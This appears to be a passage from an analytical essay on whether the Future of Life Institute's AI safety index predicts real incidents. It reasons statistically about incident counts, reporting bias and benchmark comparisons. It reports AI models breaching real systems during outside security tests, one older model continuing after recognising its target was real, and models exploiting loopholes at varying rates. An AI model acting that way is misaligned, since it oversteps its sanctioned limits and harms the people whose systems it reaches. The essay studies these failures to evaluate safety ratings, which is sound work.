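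Public incident databases have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini* page lists a bug that made the chatbot repeatedly insult itself as one incident, and the spread of apparently AI-made images about the capture of Venezuela's leader as another. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how much harm occurred.

### Why the companies with the best scores reported the most

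A developer that runs more tests has more chances for something to go wrong. Anthropic found three incidents, or about 2.1 per 100,000 runs. With so few incidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 (author's arithmetic). Comparing Anthropic with Google or Meta would require the number of similar runs at each company. For failures that affect ordinary users, the number of conversations would be a better basis for comparison, since a chatbot with 500 million users will be involved in more accidents than an equally safe one with 5 million.

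Irregular, an outside company, ran the tests in which most of these incidents occurred, so a developer that never hired it could not have had those incidents. FLI gives companies credit for outside testing. More capable models also raise the risk of an incident, because a weak model that reaches a real system by mistake may be unable to get in.

A company can also report only the incidents it finds. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but it found them only when it began its review on 23 July. A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all major AI companies. Public databases cannot supply the missing incidents if they depend on companies to disclose them. For example, *Anthropic AI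 Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is based on an article about Anthropic's own disclosure.

The invented example below shows how these differences can make the safer of two developers look worse.

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 3 | 10 |
| Expected incidents | 3 | 2 |
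| Share that become public | 90% | 20% |
| Expected public incidents | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Elm's tests go wrong more than three times as often as Cedar's, but we should expect nearly seven times as many public reports about Cedar. There is a 67% chance that the public hears of no incident at Elm (author's arithmetic).

So the lack of similar reports about xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral is weak evidence that their tests were safer. Even a developer that searches carefully and publishes everything may have nothing to report if it tests little. If it made 5,000 runs and had incidents at Anthropic's observed rate, it would have a 90% chance of seeing none (author's arithmetic).

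FLI's scoring may also have contributed to the pattern. The index gives credit for reporting serious incidents and for answering its survey, which all four companies answered in 2026. Companies that share information willingly therefore tend to score higher, and they may also be more likely to disclose an incident. This explanation fits Anthropic better than Meta or Google, which confirmed their incidents after journalists reported them.

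The 2026 incidents therefore neither refute nor confirm FLI's ranking. They are better evidence about one practice, containing models during tests. Anthropic says that checking the test environment's internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. None of FLI's 37 indicators deals specifically with containing a model while an outside company tests it. The two closest cover monitoring and control during internal use, and risk treatment, which includes containment in general. A company could do well on both, and an outside tester could still connect its model to the internet by mistake.

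### Three incidents against one

Google confirmed three incidents in Irregular's tests and Meta confirmed one. If the two companies had run the same number of comparable tests and were equally careful, each of the four incidents would be equally likely to belong to either company, like a coin toss. Four tosses have 16 possible sequences, and 10 of them produce a split of three to one or four to nil in either direction. Two equally careful companies would therefore differ at least this much with a probability of 10/16, or about 0.63.

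The same ratio becomes more informative as the numbers grow (author's arithmetic, with equal exposure).

| Incidents at the two companies | Probability of a split at least this uneven if there is no real difference |
|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.63 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.29 |
| 9 and 3 | 0.15 |
| 12 and 4 | 0.08 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.04 |

A split at this ratio would need about 20 incidents to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With fewer incidents, the split would have to be more extreme, such as six to zero.

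Even these figures are too optimistic for the 2026 incidents, which were not independent of each other as coin tosses are. According to Sabin, an Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the security issues behind Google's incidents had also led to similar incidents with other companies' models. One faulty set-up can cause several incidents in a week, so eight incidents from Irregular's tests may provide little more information than one or two independent failures.

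We can learn more from how the models behaved than from the number of incidents. According to Anthropic, the oldest of its models involved kept going after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Google says its model stopped in all three cases. Anthropic warns that its incidents were not a controlled comparison, since each model faced a different task. To find out whether newer models are more likely to stop, someone would have to give old and new models the same tasks many times.

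### Benchmarks as a substitute for incidents

Benchmarks avoid several of these problems. Every model gets the same tasks and the same number of attempts, and a developer cannot lower its failure count by not looking for failures. Benchmarks also produce enough failures to compare, whereas a serious accident may happen once a year or never.

The July index uses four sets of safety benchmarks in its current-harms domain, along with indicators on subjects such as privacy and incidents. Companies' grades in this domain broadly match their results in the other five, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how the published grades were rounded (author's arithmetic). But this is a poor test of the index because the same panel graded all six domains, so a rater effect could produce the match.

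The domain also misses much of the harm that people worry about. FLI quotes a reviewer who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI says benchmarks don't capture some harms well, including suicides and self-harm, damage to education and concentration of power. It also warns that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the total harm.

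A tester that is independent of both the index and the developers could provide a cleaner comparison. Gray Swan's tracker covers models from several of the companies that FLI grades. iAfrica reports how often they exploited loopholes:

| Model | Rate of exploiting loopholes | Developer's score in FLI's July index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 2.28 |
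| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | 2.01 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI do well on both measures. Google DeepMind's FLI score is three times xAI's, but Google's model did worse than xAI's. Two other Google models did best against hidden instructions, with Anthropic's close behind. Whether FLI's scores "predict" these results therefore depends on which test and which Google model we choose.

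These tests measure models, and a developer's practices are only one influence on the results. Gray Swan also found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so the number of attempts a tester allows can change how safe a model appears. A model's resistance to hidden instructions also doesn't show whether its developer protects whistleblowers or would delay a dangerous release.

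In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Each company could find weaknesses that its rival's staff had missed, and had less reason to be lenient than when testing its own models. But the two companies used different tests, so their results are not directly comparable. Both companies also already score well, so the exchange is little help in checking whether low scorers have worse models.

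### Ratings that have faced this test

Environmental ratings of companies are older than safety ratings of AI developers, and researchers have compared them with later events. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied the ratings of Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini (KLD), which were then the most widely used. KLD recorded "strengths", such as efforts to prevent pollution, separately from "concerns", such as trouble with regulators.

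The concerns summarised companies' past environmental performance fairly well. In a working-paper version of the study, Chatterji and colleagues report that companies with more concerns also had more pollution and more violations in later years. The difference was small, but larger than chance would readily explain. The strengths did not accurately predict either. The researchers also found that KLD was not making the best use of public data, so a rating that used the data better might have predicted these outcomes better.

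The result on strengths is the less encouraging one for AI indices. Most of FLI's indicators credit a company for something it has published, promised or set up, so they are more like KLD's strengths than its concerns. The record of major incidents is closer to a concern, but it is only one of 37 indicators.

Ratings can also predict some subjects better than others. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity*, a later study of the same firm's ratings, found that those for diversity and governance did predict companies' later performance, and that past performance did not entirely explain why. An AI index might similarly be good at predicting, for example, whether a company will publish test results, but bad at predicting whether its models will cause accidents.

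These findings may not apply to AI. Regulators collect data on pollution and violations from many companies under common rules, but there is no comparable record of AI incidents. A factory may run in much the same way for years, whereas a developer can replace its flagship model within months of a rating. The worst harms that AI indices consider, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, may be too rare to count, so a developer with poor precautions could go years without one.

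A rating may also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Social responsibility do outside ratings affect companies* describes a study by Chatterji and Toffel of how nearly 600 US firms responded when KLD extended its ratings to more companies. Firms with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than others. Similarly, a developer that fixes its problems because of a bad grade may have few failures afterwards, which would make the grade look like a poor prediction even though it was accurate and useful.

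FLI could make a similar comparison using its July 2026 scores. It would have to decide now what counts as a failure, then ask all nine companies how many tests they run and whether they search the records for incidents. After perhaps two years, it could compare each company's failure rate with its original score. With only nine companies, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so FLI could detect only a strong relationship. The comparison would be easier if companies adopted METR's proposal to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.
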